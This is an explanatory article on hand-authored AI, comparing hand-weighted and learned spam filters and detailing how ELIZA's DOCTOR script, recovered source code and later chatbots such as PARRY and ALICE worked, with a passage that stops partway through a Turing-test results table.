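# Rule-based and hand-authored AI: ELIZA, expert systems, decision trees and scripted game characters

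## What it means for an AI system to be written by hand

Rule-based, or hand-authored, artificial intelligence is software that follows instructions written by people. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that held typed conversations, worked this way. So did the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which gave specialist advice in fields such as medicine, and so do many video game characters. These programs do not learn from use. A game character that keeps walking into the same trap will do so until a developer rewrites its instructions. Most prominent AI systems today come instead from machine learning, in which a computer works out a program's behaviour from data. People often use "AI" and "machine learning" interchangeably.

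A hand-authored system is a program whose rules, structure and numbers people chose themselves, without computing them from examples or experience. A rule is an instruction of the form "if this condition holds, do or conclude that". A parameter is a number inside a program that affects its output, such as the points an email filter adds for a suspicious word. A person can type in a parameter, or a computer can calculate it. Machine learning methods set a program's behaviour automatically from data or experience, often by calculating its parameters.

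Researchers usually treat machine learning as one part of AI, because they define AI by what a system does and machine learning by how the system came to do it. Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, follow this usage in their joint vocabulary, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). They define an AI system as any engineered system that produces outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. This definition doesn't require learning, and ISO/IEC count an expert system, whose knowledge comes from human specialists, as an AI system. An overview of computational methods in AI by ISO/IEC (2021) also covers both machine learning and methods that don't use it. *Machine learning (ML)*, ISO's introduction for general readers, describes machine learning as a type of AI that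 adjusts a model's parameters until its behaviour reflects data or experience. These standards only record a common usage, and some laws define AI more narrowly.

### Two spam filters

Spam filters show the difference well, because programmers have built them both ways. In an invented example, someone writes a filter by hand, choosing four words and assigning points to each: 2 for "click", 1 for "free", 3 for "prize" and −2 for "meeting", since spam rarely mentions meetings. The filter adds up the points for the words in a message and moves the message to the junk folder if the total is more than 3. "Click here to claim your free prize" scores 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 and goes to junk. "Click here to confirm the meeting" scores 2 − 2 = 0 and reaches the inbox.

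A second invented filter has the same four words and the same limit of 3, but nobody sets the points by hand. Its author supplies 200 old emails, 100 labelled as spam and 100 as good, and a program counts how many in each group contain each word.

| Word | Spam containing it (of 100) | Good mail containing it (of 100) | Ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| click | 40 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| free | 40 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
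| prize | 16 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| meeting | 5 | 20 | 1/4 | −2 |

A word's points are the base-2 logarithm of its ratio, which is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to the ratio. Logarithms are used because of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. With equal amounts of spam and good mail, the odds start at even, and each word multiplies them by its ratio. The prize message therefore ends at 4 × 2 × 8 = 64 to 1 in favour of spam. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the message scores 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 points. The limit of 3 points corresponds to odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89%.

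This calculation ignores the evidence from words that are absent, and it treats the words as statistically independent within each pile of mail. Real words are not independent. Massey, Thomure and colleagues, in *Learning Spam*, call the assumption "wrong, but surprisingly harmless in practice". They also give the general form of a filter that adds points. It marks a message as spam when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ > w₀

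where each x is 1 if the message has a certain feature and 0 if it does not, each w is the weight (the points) for that feature, and w₀ is the limit. Both invented filters fit this formula, with the same features, weights and limit. They are the same program and will give the same verdict on every email anyone ever sends. No inspection of the finished filters could show which set of points a person chose and which a computer calculated.

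The difference appears when the user's email changes. Suppose the user starts working for a charity that runs raffles, and "prize" now appears in 16 of 100 good emails as well as 16 of 100 spam emails. After a fresh count, the ratio is 1 and the word carries no points, so "Click here to claim your free prize" drops to a total of 3 and reaches the inbox. In the hand-written filter, "prize" keeps its 3 points until somebody changes the list.

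In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes spending about six months writing software by hand to look for individual features of spam. Looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly caught 1.2% of the good mail. But the last few percent of spam was very hard to recognise, and stricter rules caught more good mail. Graham then counted the words in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 good emails and calculated a spam probability for each word. He found signs of spam that he had not thought of, such as "ff0000", the code for bright red in a web page, which was as good an indicator as any pornographic term. On his own mail, the new filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no good ones.

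That result came from one person's mailbox, and Graham was arguing for the method. *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering* (Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, 2000) reports a more controlled comparison, using 1,099 messages, 481 of them spam. The 58 keyword patterns supplied with Microsoft Outlook 2000 caught 53% of the spam, and 95% of what they caught was spam. A learned filter, always tested on messages held back from its training, caught 84% of the spam, and 97% of what it caught was spam. The comparison was somewhat uneven, since the learned filter had trained on the same person's mail while Microsoft's patterns had to serve everybody. But fitting a written filter to each user takes time and expertise, which was part of the case for learning. Neither filter was safe enough to delete mail unseen. When the researchers counted losing one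 good message as 999 times as bad as letting one spam message through, both filters did worse than no filter.

### Who chose the structure, and who or what set the numbers?

It is more useful to ask who chose a system's structure, and who or what set its numbers, than simply to call it "written" or "learned". In both invented filters, people chose the structure, which consists of the four words, the adding of points and the comparison with a limit. They also set the limit itself. Only the points on the words had different origins.

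SpamAssassin, a free spam filter that programmers have maintained for more than twenty years, has had its weights set in different ways over its lifetime. Its developers wrote several hundred yes-or-no rules by hand, and at first, as Massey and colleagues recount, they also hand-tuned the weights, which are the scores each rule adds. Later they used a genetic algorithm, a method that generates better sets of weights from the best of many trial sets. According to the project's wiki, versions of Apache SpamAssassin after 3.0.0 got their scores from a perceptron, a simple learning method that adjusts the weights slightly whenever they produce a wrong answer. Under all these methods, people wrote the rules and the filter added up their scores.

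People still help set the scores. In the procedure described in Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, about 15 volunteers sort their own mail by hand, making a collection of roughly a million messages, and run the filter's rules over it. A program then looks for the scores that classify as many of those messages correctly as possible. The developers post the proposed scores, comment on them, adjust them and vote. Some of the calculated scores look odd. One family of rules depends on the probability that a message is spam, and SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* notes that the rule for a lower probability can carry more points than the rule for a higher one. This works because the most blatant spam sets off many other rules, so its total is still high enough. A person setting the scores one at a time would be unlikely to choose these values.

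Learned filters also contain numbers that people picked. By trial and error, Graham decided to double every count from the good mail, which makes the filter less likely to block it. In the invented filter, the same step would halve every ratio and so lower every word's score by exactly one point. Graham also chose to give any word new to the filter a spam probability of 0.4, to use only the fifteen most telling words in a message, and to block anything with a probability above 0.9.

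A system's structure can also come partly from people and partly from data. In 1998 Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, gave their learning program the words of each message, along with about 35 phrases and 20 other features that people had thought up, such as whether the message had an attachment. A calculation then kept the 500 most informative features. In a test on 251 messages, the filter caught 94.3% of the junk with words alone. With the added features it caught 98.3% and blocked no good mail. The test was small, but it suggests that human choices about what to look at can improve a filter whose numbers come from data. Massey and colleagues instead replaced SpamAssassin's hand-made features, whose upkeep they describe as "a tremendous amount of work", with words that a calculation had selected, and came close to the same accuracy.

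A rough test for mixed cases like these is whether different examples would have changed the program's behaviour without a person editing the program. If so, at least part of the program comes from machine learning. "Program" here includes any list or table that the software reads. This test is not an established definition.

Graham read thousands of spam messages while writing his early rules. Different messages would no doubt have led him to different rules, but only because he would have typed those in instead, so his rules were hand-authored despite the evidence behind them. A learned filter may never change after its maker ships it, but it still counts as learned because other training mail would have produced other numbers.

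The test works less well on programs that only keep records. Graham mentions filters that let through mail from any address the user has ever written to. Different outgoing mail would produce a different list without anyone editing it, so the filter passes the test, although few people would call the list machine learning. Massey and colleagues offer a broad definition that has the same problem, in which a machine learner is anything that modifies its current behaviour by taking remembered past results into account.

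### Decision trees and symbolic AI

Asking whether a system was written by hand matters most for decision trees, because a person or a program can make them. A decision tree is a branching set of questions that ends in a decision. One for email might first check whether the message contains "prize". If it does not, the message goes to the inbox. If it does, the tree checks for "meeting" and sends the message to the inbox if that word is present and to the junk folder if it is not. A person can easily draw this tree by hand. A program could produce the same tree from labelled mail by repeatedly picking the question that best separates spam from good messages, a method Massey and colleagues used. The term "decision tree" covers both kinds, but only the tree grown from data is machine learning. ISO/IEC list decision trees among their examples of machine learning algorithms, which is correct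 for the grown kind but easily leaves the impression that every decision tree is learned from data.

The word "symbolic" causes a similar confusion. Early AI research was largely symbolic, meaning that researchers used symbols with definite meanings to represent facts and problems, and wrote explicit rules for manipulating them. One example from the 1950s is Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw that proved theorems in logic. But some programs of the period also learned. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that was given a list of features that might matter in the game and learned how much each one counted and in which direction. In 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland named the symbolic tradition "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. He was naming a theory of intelligence, which holds that dealing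 with things intelligently depends on reasoning about them, and that reasoning amounts to the automatic manipulation of symbols inside the mind or machine.

Many people now use the name more loosely, for almost any program built from explicit instructions. This usage fails to distinguish how a system represents what it works on from where its contents came from. These are separate properties, since a computer can learn symbolic rules from data, and a person can write a filter that does little except add numbers. "Hand-authored" refers only to where the contents came from.

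### The general program and what it reads

These systems often keep the written content separate from the general program that applies it. In the invented spam filter, the general program is a few lines of code that look up words in a separate table, add their points and compare the total with a limit. Replacing the table with one for German words would make a German filter without any change to the code. ELIZA reads its keywords and replies from a file called a script. In an expert system, the general program is the inference engine, which applies a knowledge base of stored rules and facts. A program that follows decision trees can likewise follow any tree in the right format, including one drawn by a nurse or generated by a computer.

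The arrangement lets people who know the subject work on the content without rebuilding the software. A system's behaviour can also change while its main program stays the same. Apache SpamAssassin released version 4.0.2 in August 2025, but the project continuously updates its rules online, using both developers' contributions and automated processing of mail. Two users with the same version can therefore get different verdicts on the same message if one has not fetched the latest rules.

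## How ELIZA turns a script into conversation

ELIZA holds a typed conversation by finding a keyword in the user's sentence and building a reply from the words around it. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote it in the mid-1960s for an IBM 7094, a large computer that several people could use at once from typewriter terminals. His paper *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains the procedure and includes a sample conversation and the full text of DOCTOR, a script that makes the program respond roughly as a psychotherapist might. A reader can use the script to work out why the program gave nearly every reply in the sample.

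### From sentence to reply

The program goes through a sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords that it built from the script. Most words aren't in the dictionary; the largest one Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

When the scan reaches a comma or full stop, the program discards everything after the mark if it has already found a keyword, and everything before the mark if it hasn't. It drops "Well" from "Well, my boyfriend made me come here" and "that much seems certain" from "I need some help, that much seems certain". The program therefore works on only a single phrase or sentence.

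A phrase can contain several keywords, so the script's author can give each one a rank, which defaults to 0. The keyword with the highest rank decides the reply, and in a tie the program uses the earlier one. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me". If "I" decided the reply, the program might print "You say you know everybody laughed at you". He thought that people who talk about "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind, so he ranked that word higher and had the program ask who it was. The highest rank in DOCTOR is 50, for "computer" and "machine". Mentioning either usually brings a question such as "DO COMPUTERS WORRY YOU".

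The program also swaps pronouns as it scans. "I" and "me" become "you", "my" becomes "your", "you" becomes "I", and "am" becomes "are". It makes these swaps without regard to context, so "You are very helpful" turns into "I are very helpful", and the script's author has to word the replies to make them grammatical.

Next the program tries the rules for the selected keyword. A decomposition rule is a template that splits the text into numbered parts, and a reassembly rule builds a reply from those parts. In a template, 0 stands for any number of words, including none, and any other number stands for exactly that many words. Weizenbaum introduced these rules with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The template (0 YOU 0 ME) splits it into four parts, and the reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) inserts the third part, "hate", into the reply.

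| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0 | YOU | 0 | ME |
| Matching words | It seems that | you | hate | me |

In the reassembly rule, the 3 means "put part 3 here". The program drops "It seems that", places "hate" among the fixed words and prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU". The rule would work the same way with any other verb because it doesn't depend on what "hate" means. The template (0 YOU 1 ME) would also match this input, but it would fail on "It seems you hate and love me", which has three words between "you" and "me".

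Weizenbaum simplified the example slightly. The working program has already swapped the pronouns by this stage, so it tests "It seems that I hate you" against the DOCTOR template (0 I 0 YOU). Part 3 is still "hate". DOCTOR lists seven replies for that template, and the third is "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU".

The program tries a keyword's templates in the order the author wrote them and stops at the first match, so authors put specific templates above general ones. Each time a template matches, the program uses the next reply in that template's list, returning to the first after the last. The sample conversation uses every reply in the list for one template, which belongs to the keyword "my" and requires a family word, such as "mother", somewhere after it. Part 4 of the matched input is the family word and part 5 is whatever follows.

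| Reassembly rule, in script order | Sentence from the sample | Words filled in |
|---|---|---|
| TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY | Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother. | none |
| WHO ELSE IN YOUR FAMILY 5 | My mother takes care of me. | TAKES CARE OF YOU |
| YOUR 4 | My father. | FATHER |
| WHAT ELSE COMES TO MIND WHEN YOU THINK OF YOUR 4 | My father is afraid of everybody. | FATHER |

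These replies read like a therapist gradually drawing out a family history, but the program was working its way down a list.

Scripts can also send the program from one set of rules to another. DOCTOR has no separate rules for "how" and "when" and uses those for "what". An instruction called PRE rewrites the text before passing it on, so a sentence with "I'm" can reach the rules for "I". Another instruction, NEWKEY, makes the program drop the current keyword and use the next one found in the sentence. DOCTOR uses NEWKEY for "like", which has a rank of 10. "You are like my father in some ways" contains "are" before "like", so it gets a question about resemblance. "I like dogs" has no such verb, so the program moves on to the rules for "I" and prints "YOU SAY YOU LIKE DOGS".

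### How "Bullies" brings back the boyfriend

The user's last message in the sample is the single word "Bullies", which is not a keyword. Every script must include some stock remarks for messages without a keyword, and DOCTOR has four, including "PLEASE GO ON". But the program instead printed a question about whether the bullies had anything to do with the boyfriend, whom the user had mentioned twelve messages earlier.

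ELIZA had prepared that question when the user mentioned her boyfriend. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranked keyword, the program makes an extra reply and stores it. It answered the boyfriend sentence immediately with "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". It also stored a reply made from the memory rule DOES THAT HAVE ANYTHING TO DO WITH THE FACT THAT YOUR 3, with "boyfriend made you come here" as part 3. By the published rules, replies made from the four sentences about the user's mother and father in the table above then joined the queue. The program uses the oldest stored reply first, so it returned to the boyfriend even though the user had just been talking about her father. The result seems perceptive because a reader can easily imagine a link between a bully and a boyfriend who makes someone see a therapist.

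Weizenbaum wrote only that a stored reply appears when "a certain counting mechanism" is in a particular state. The original source code came to light in 2021, and Shrager (2021) reports in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* that its counter runs from 1 to 4 and then starts again. If a message has no keyword, the program uses a stored reply only when the counter is at 4. Otherwise it gives a stock remark. Weizenbaum also described the choice among the four memory rules as random. Hay explains in *A Certain Counting Mechanism* that the code instead bases the choice on a calculation from the last word of the message, so messages that end in the same word get the same rule.

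### Replies that make no sense

The templates test only which words are present and in what order. Under the published rules, typing "I am not sad" into a freshly started DOCTOR produces "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE SAD". The program first swaps the pronouns, giving "You are not sad". This matches a template made up of "you are", then any words at all, then "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". The reply leaves out the words in the middle, in this case "not".

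Other replies are ungrammatical. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) records a session with the original program in which "your spoon is too big" drew the reply "ARE YOU WORRIED ABOUT SOMEONE ELSES SPOON IS TOO BIG". The rule works if only a noun follows "your", as in "She took your spoon", but the template accepts everything up to the end of the phrase. An author could add a stricter template above it to catch sentences like this one, but as with Graham's hand-written spam rules, each repair would cover only the cases somebody had thought of.

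### "A script is data"

Weizenbaum stressed that "a script is data" and not part of the program. All of the therapist's manner comes from the script, so replacing the script produces a different conversational partner. By 1966 there were scripts in Welsh and German. In a 1967 paper, he compared ELIZA to an actor who depends on a script for his lines.

The script also holds what little information about the world the system has. For example, the rule for "everybody" rests on Weizenbaum's belief about how people use the word. He thought that writing such rules clearly showed the limits of an author's understanding of a subject. But some of ELIZA's limits are in the program itself, and no script can remove them. ELIZA discards all but a few messages, which it stores for later, and it draws no conclusions from any of them. If a user said he was unmarried and later talked about his wife, the program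 could not detect the contradiction.

Many later copies of ELIZA included only DOCTOR, the therapist script, so people came to treat the program and the script as the same thing. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue against this in an article about their book *Inventing ELIZA* (MIT Press, 2026), which draws on several university archives. They found evidence of a script called ARITHM for teaching mathematics, and of YAPYAP, which psychiatric researchers used at Massachusetts General Hospital. Another script, SPACKS, dealt with a poem by Barry Spacks about Belsen, the Nazi concentration camp, and another was a parody of Richard Nixon. They also distinguish at least five versions of the program. Versions from 1967 onwards could run several scripts at once and pass information between them, and teachers used them at MIT and Harvard. Their source code is still missing.

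DOCTOR became the famous script partly because its setting hid the program's lack of knowledge. Weizenbaum modelled it on Rogerian therapy, named after the psychologist Carl Rogers, in which the therapist often reflects the client's statements back. He wanted a kind of conversation in which one side could pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question and credits the psychiatrist with knowledge and insight. ELIZA benefits from the same assumption, and Weizenbaum found that it performed best when users were first told to talk to it as they would to a psychiatrist.

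### The code found in 2021

Weizenbaum published the script but never the program, and for decades most people met ELIZA through copies. Soon after the 1966 paper appeared, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company BBN, wrote a Lisp version from Weizenbaum's description. It spread through universities over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977, just as home computers were going on sale, the magazine *Creative Computing* printed a short version that Jeff Shrager had written in BASIC. ELIZAGEN's *The Genealogy of ELIZA*, a comparison of 27 versions, finds that Cosell's kept the whole of the original design. The BASIC versions and their relatives typically drop the ranking of keywords and the stored replies, so people who judged ELIZA by one of these were judging a simpler program that could not return to an earlier remark, such as the one about the boyfriend.

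In 2021 Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original source code among Weizenbaum's papers. To run it, Lane and colleagues typed in most of its roughly 2,600 lines by hand, because scanning software read the faded print poorly. They wrote replacements for several missing functions and corrected a one-character error that had been crashing the program. On 21 December 2024 ELIZA ran again on a simulated IBM 7094, under a restored copy of MIT's original operating system. About 96% of the code was unchanged from the printout.

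The printout differs slightly from the program Weizenbaum described. It lacks PRE, NEWKEY and a list of runner-up keywords to fall back on. A keyword can use another keyword's rules, but an individual reply can't send the program to another set of rules. Still, when the team gave it the published DOCTOR script, with some misprints corrected, its output matched the sample conversation except in two places. They had to type "I am depressed" instead of "I'm depressed", because the contraction relies on PRE. Where the published program printed a question about the resemblance to the user's father, the recovered one printed "= DIT", the name of the set of rules it should have moved to.

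The code also contains a rule that the paper leaves out. Berry and colleagues point out that the program cuts the text at the word "but", as well as at commas and full stops. This explains a reply in the sample that the published rules can't. The user tells ELIZA that it is not very aggressive but that it doesn't want her to notice. ELIZA replies, "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE", repeating only the part before "but". Without the cut, the reply would have included the rest of her sentence.

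Running the program also exposed a bug that would have been hard to find by reading the code. The input "you are 999 today" makes ELIZA crash. ELIZA relies on SLIP, a set of list-handling routines Weizenbaum had written earlier, and SLIP treats a typed number as a pointer, the address of a place in memory. The program then looks up whatever is at that address. Lane and colleagues left the bug in to preserve the program as it was.

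### Is teaching ELIZA a form of learning?

Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess, because a "teacher" could keep improving its language. He wrote little more about this in his paper, but the recovered code includes a complete teaching mode. A user who types a plus sign gets the response "PLEASE INSTRUCT ME" and can then change the script during the conversation. ADD gives a keyword a new template with its replies, SUBST replaces one reply with another, and RANK changes a keyword's priority. Other commands display the rules or return the user to the conversation, and the user can save the altered script for later use.

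In the session that Lane and colleagues published, the user created a keyword, "hi", with the template (HI 0) and the reply HELLO FROM 2, then used SUBST to change the reply to GOODBYE 2. But "hi to all my friends" produced only "YOUR FRIENDS", because "my" has a rank of 2 in DOCTOR and the new keyword had none. After the command RANK HI 9, the same sentence produced "GOODBYE TO ALL YOUR FRIENDS".

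This is not machine learning under the working test, which asks whether different examples would have changed the program's behaviour without a person editing it. The script counts as part of the program, so the teacher's commands are edits, even when typed mid-conversation. A thousand users could greet ELIZA with "hi" and it would never gain a rule for the word unless one of them typed the rule in. The program would pass the test if it adjusted its own ranks, say by counting which replies led users to write more.

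Even without an edit to the script, the user's earlier messages can alter later replies, because they determine which replies are in storage and how far the program has moved down each list. Taken literally, that passes the test. An email filter that lets through any address the user has written to raises the same difficulty, because it also keeps a record and applies fixed rules to it. Weizenbaum did not present the 1966 program as one that learned by talking, though he hoped that a future version would gain knowledge directly from its conversations.

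### A research platform or a chatbot?

Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum set out to build a platform for studying how people interpret what a machine tells them, not a chatbot, and that DOCTOR was a demonstration he lost control of. As evidence, Shrager cites the full title of the 1966 paper, which calls ELIZA a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. He also cites Weizenbaum's 1962 article "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", about a program that played the board game gomoku. The article focused more on the impression the program made on people than on how well it played.

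The 1966 paper also proposes experiments. Researchers could lead people to believe that a human in another room was typing the replies, then make the replies steadily worse to find out when people stopped believing this. They could tell other participants that the replies came from a machine, then ask what those participants had come to believe about it. An unpublished outline from Weizenbaum's archive, signed by him, describes further experiments. It opens with the observation that people can feel understood when the listener has grasped only a fragment of what they said.

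This is good evidence that Weizenbaum had research in mind, but weaker evidence that he did not also want a program that could converse. The same paper introduces ELIZA as a program that makes conversation with a computer possible, and discusses how to turn something like it into an effective way for people and machines to communicate. In a later interview with the writer Pamela McCorduck, Weizenbaum dwelt on finding a setting in which ignorance would not spoil the illusion of understanding. He could easily have had both aims, since an experiment on how people interpret a conversational program requires such a program. *Inventing ELIZA*, which Shrager co-wrote, still has "the First Chatbot" in its subtitle.

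Weizenbaum never carried out the experiments. At MIT, other people developed ELIZA mainly for teaching. The psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital came closer to the original plan. They valued the program because it kept one side of a conversation constant while they studied the person on the other.

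## How people responded to ELIZA and later scripted chatbots

Most of what is known about ELIZA's first users comes from a few stories, many told by Weizenbaum. In his 1966 paper, he wrote that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he didn't say how many.

### The secretary who asked for privacy

The best-known story about ELIZA's users appears in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967). Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it and, after typing a few sentences while he watched, asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum offered this as evidence that the program kept up the illusion of understanding. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he told nearly the same story as a warning, adding that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful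 delusional thinking in quite normal people".

She may have made her request because she felt that the program understood her, or just because she didn't want her employer to read what she was typing. Weizenbaum also told new users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, pretend they were talking to one, and never step out of the role. He noted that the replies quickly got worse when somebody did. People who typed personal things into DOCTOR were therefore partly following instructions.

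Later writers embellished the story. Richard Wallace, who created the later chatbot ALICE, wrote that secretaries spent hours confiding in the program, and that Weizenbaum's own secretary was outraged to learn he could read the logs. A Seton Hill University page quotes this version. The 1967 account mentions neither the hours nor the logs.

Other writers have confused the secretary with the "young lady" in the published sample conversation, who mentions her boyfriend. Berry and Ciston (2024) looked for both women in MIT's archives and found several versions of the sample. In one dated 22 March 1965, the user types "He's right. I am unhappy" and hopes to get along better with her father. The published version changes "He's right" to "It's true" and her father to her mother. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably drew on more than one conversation, and that the young lady may be a composite.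 The sample is therefore poor evidence of how any one person reacted. Berry and Ciston are confident that the secretary used ELIZA. In August 2024 they added that they believed they knew her name and were deciding how to acknowledge her.

Another story comes from Daniel Bobrow, who worked at BBN, where Cosell wrote his copy of ELIZA. A BBN vice president came in one Saturday morning to use a computer for a demonstration. He found a note on a teletype telling people to type their messages into it, and he mistook a version of ELIZA for Bobrow. *A Turing Test Passed*, an account in the Computer History Museum's archive, calls this one of the first times a computer was known to have passed Alan Turing's imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. In that game, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the person. The vice president was not acting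 as a judge and had no reason to suspect that a program was answering him.

### The ELIZA effect

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a computer program with more understanding or intelligence than it has. IEEE Spectrum says Weizenbaum named it, but Berry and Ciston say the name came later. They quote definitions from two 1990s books, one by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the other by the sociologist Sherry Turkle. Hofstadter describes people reading too much understanding into strings of symbols, especially words. Turkle's definition covers any responsive program, and she adds that very little interaction is enough to trigger the effect.

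People use the term for several reactions. The BBN vice president thought a human was typing. Someone else might know that ELIZA is a program and still think it understands them. A third person might believe neither of these things and still find it easy to confide in the program, as people do in a diary. The secretary clearly didn't make the vice president's mistake, but the story fits either of the other two reactions.

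In 1967 Weizenbaum argued that ELIZA could impress people because speakers credit the other party in a conversation with knowledge and insight. A speaker keeps this picture as long as the replies can be made to fit it. An odd reply may even improve the picture, because the speaker thinks up a clever reason for the reply. But if the excuses become too many or start to contradict each other, the speaker may abandon the picture and decide that the other party is "not, after all, as smart as I thought".

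Weizenbaum's phrase "delusional thinking" seems too strong. Shrager argues that ELIZA's users were doing what people do all the time, working out a meaning for whatever they hear or read. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel took a similar view when he studied people's conversations with ELIZA in the late 1960s. According to Shrager, Garfinkel was interested in how the program left people to make sense of its replies while still giving them the feeling of a real conversation. Garfinkel never published the research. Weizenbaum's stories can't settle the disagreement, because he doesn't report asking the people in them what they thought the program was doing.

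### Should a program do a therapist's work?

Some psychiatrists thought DOCTOR could become a real treatment. The most prominent was Kenneth Colby of Stanford University, a friend of Weizenbaum's who had advised him on SLIP, the list-handling routines that ELIZA relies on. According to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, Colby had worked at a big state mental hospital where patients could expect to see a therapist at most once a month. A program would be cheaper than a therapist and could reach people who had none, and patients might talk to it more freely.

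Weizenbaum later told the writer Pamela McCorduck that many psychiatrists around Cambridge, Massachusetts, had urged him to develop ELIZA for this purpose. He called them "instant converts". The psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital were much more cautious, and he said they helped him hold off the others.

Weizenbaum came to find the idea of computers as therapists repugnant. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* he wrote that even to ask what a judge or a psychiatrist knows that we cannot tell a computer was "a monstrous obscenity". This moral objection would apply even to a program far better than ELIZA. He had begun to develop it in his 1967 paper, where he argued that people understand each other only well enough for some purpose, never fully, so it would be unfair to demand full understanding from a machine. He wrote that anyone who says a machine will never understand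 certain ideas can mean at most that those ideas belong to purposes unsuitable for machines. He later treated therapy as one of those purposes.

According to IEEE Spectrum's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason* also argues that people had come to see themselves as isolated cogs in a large, uncaring machine, and wanted connection so badly that they set aside their judgement and believed a program could care about them. A few anecdotes about people at MIT can't support such a broad claim about society. Weizenbaum's warning about leaving important decisions to machines doesn't depend on that claim, and Janet Murray returns to the warning in a new book, as MIT News noted in November 2026.

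Colby and Weizenbaum were to some extent arguing about different things. Colby's case depends on whether a program helps patients, which a trial can test. Weizenbaum could have accepted a good trial result and still objected. But his objection does not help the patients Colby wanted the program for, who see a therapist once a month.

Researchers have since run the kind of trials needed to test Colby's case. Gaffney and colleagues (2014) and Bird and colleagues (2018) compared ELIZA with MYLO, a program that asks questions meant to help people think through a problem. In both trials, people felt less distressed after using either program, though they rated MYLO as more helpful. Everyone used one of the two programs, so the trials can't show how much of the improvement came from the programs rather than from the passing of time or from putting a problem into words.

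Woebot, a phone app launched in 2017, came closer to what Colby had in mind. The company's staff wrote the app's replies in advance, based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. In its first controlled trial, published the same year, 70 young adults either used Woebot for two weeks or received an e-book about depression. Symptoms of depression fell more in the Woebot group, but the two groups did not differ on anxiety. The trial was small and short, and the company's founder, Alison Darcy, co-wrote the paper. The company closed the app on 30 June 2025. Darcy mainly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration.

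### PARRY and ALICE

Colby also wrote PARRY, a program from the early 1970s that imitated a patient with paranoid schizophrenia. Like ELIZA, it matched patterns and filled in templates, but it also stored numbers that stood for states such as fear and anger. The numbers rose when the user typed something that PARRY's rules classed as threatening or insulting, and high numbers led to hostile or evasive replies. The same question could therefore get a calm answer early in a conversation and an angry one later. People wrote the rules for raising and lowering the numbers, so PARRY is also hand-authored.

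Shrager quotes Colby's description of a more advanced version. Unlike ELIZA, which had no representation of what a sentence meant, this version turned each sentence into a branching structure and matched it to one of a set of stored meanings. Another part of the program then used that meaning to simulate either paranoid or ordinary thinking.

*Who are you?* (2026) points out that Weizenbaum objected when people treated ELIZA as a candidate for the Turing test. Colby, however, deliberately tested PARRY this way. In 1972 he and his colleagues published what they called "Turing-like indistinguishability tests", in which psychiatrists read transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real patients and tried to tell which were which. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing. PARRY's character helped, because someone with paranoia may dodge a question or abruptly change the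 subject, so the program's failure to follow the conversation could look like a symptom. The therapist role in the DOCTOR script helped hide ELIZA's failures in a similar way.

ALICE, which Wallace began in 1995, was meant to chat about anything. Its rules, written in a format called AIML, each pair a pattern with a template for the reply. A rule might pair "MY NAME IS", followed by any words, with "Nice to meet you", followed by the same words. A template can also rewrite the user's sentence and look it up again, so dozens of ways of asking a question can lead to one answer. ELIZA's scripts could do something similar, but ALICE had tens of thousands of hand-written rules. Judges named it the most humanlike entrant three times in the Loebner Prize, an annual competition modelled on the Turing test. The competition ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize, which was reserved for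 a program that convincingly passed.

### ELIZA in modern Turing tests

Experiments in the 2020s give better evidence of how convincing ELIZA is. They used it as a baseline for language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of writing. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. In each round, a judge exchanged messages with a human witness and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which one was human. Everyone played some rounds as the judge and others as the witness. In a later experiment with 205 new participants, each conversation lasted a full fifteen minutes.

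| Program | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | not tested |
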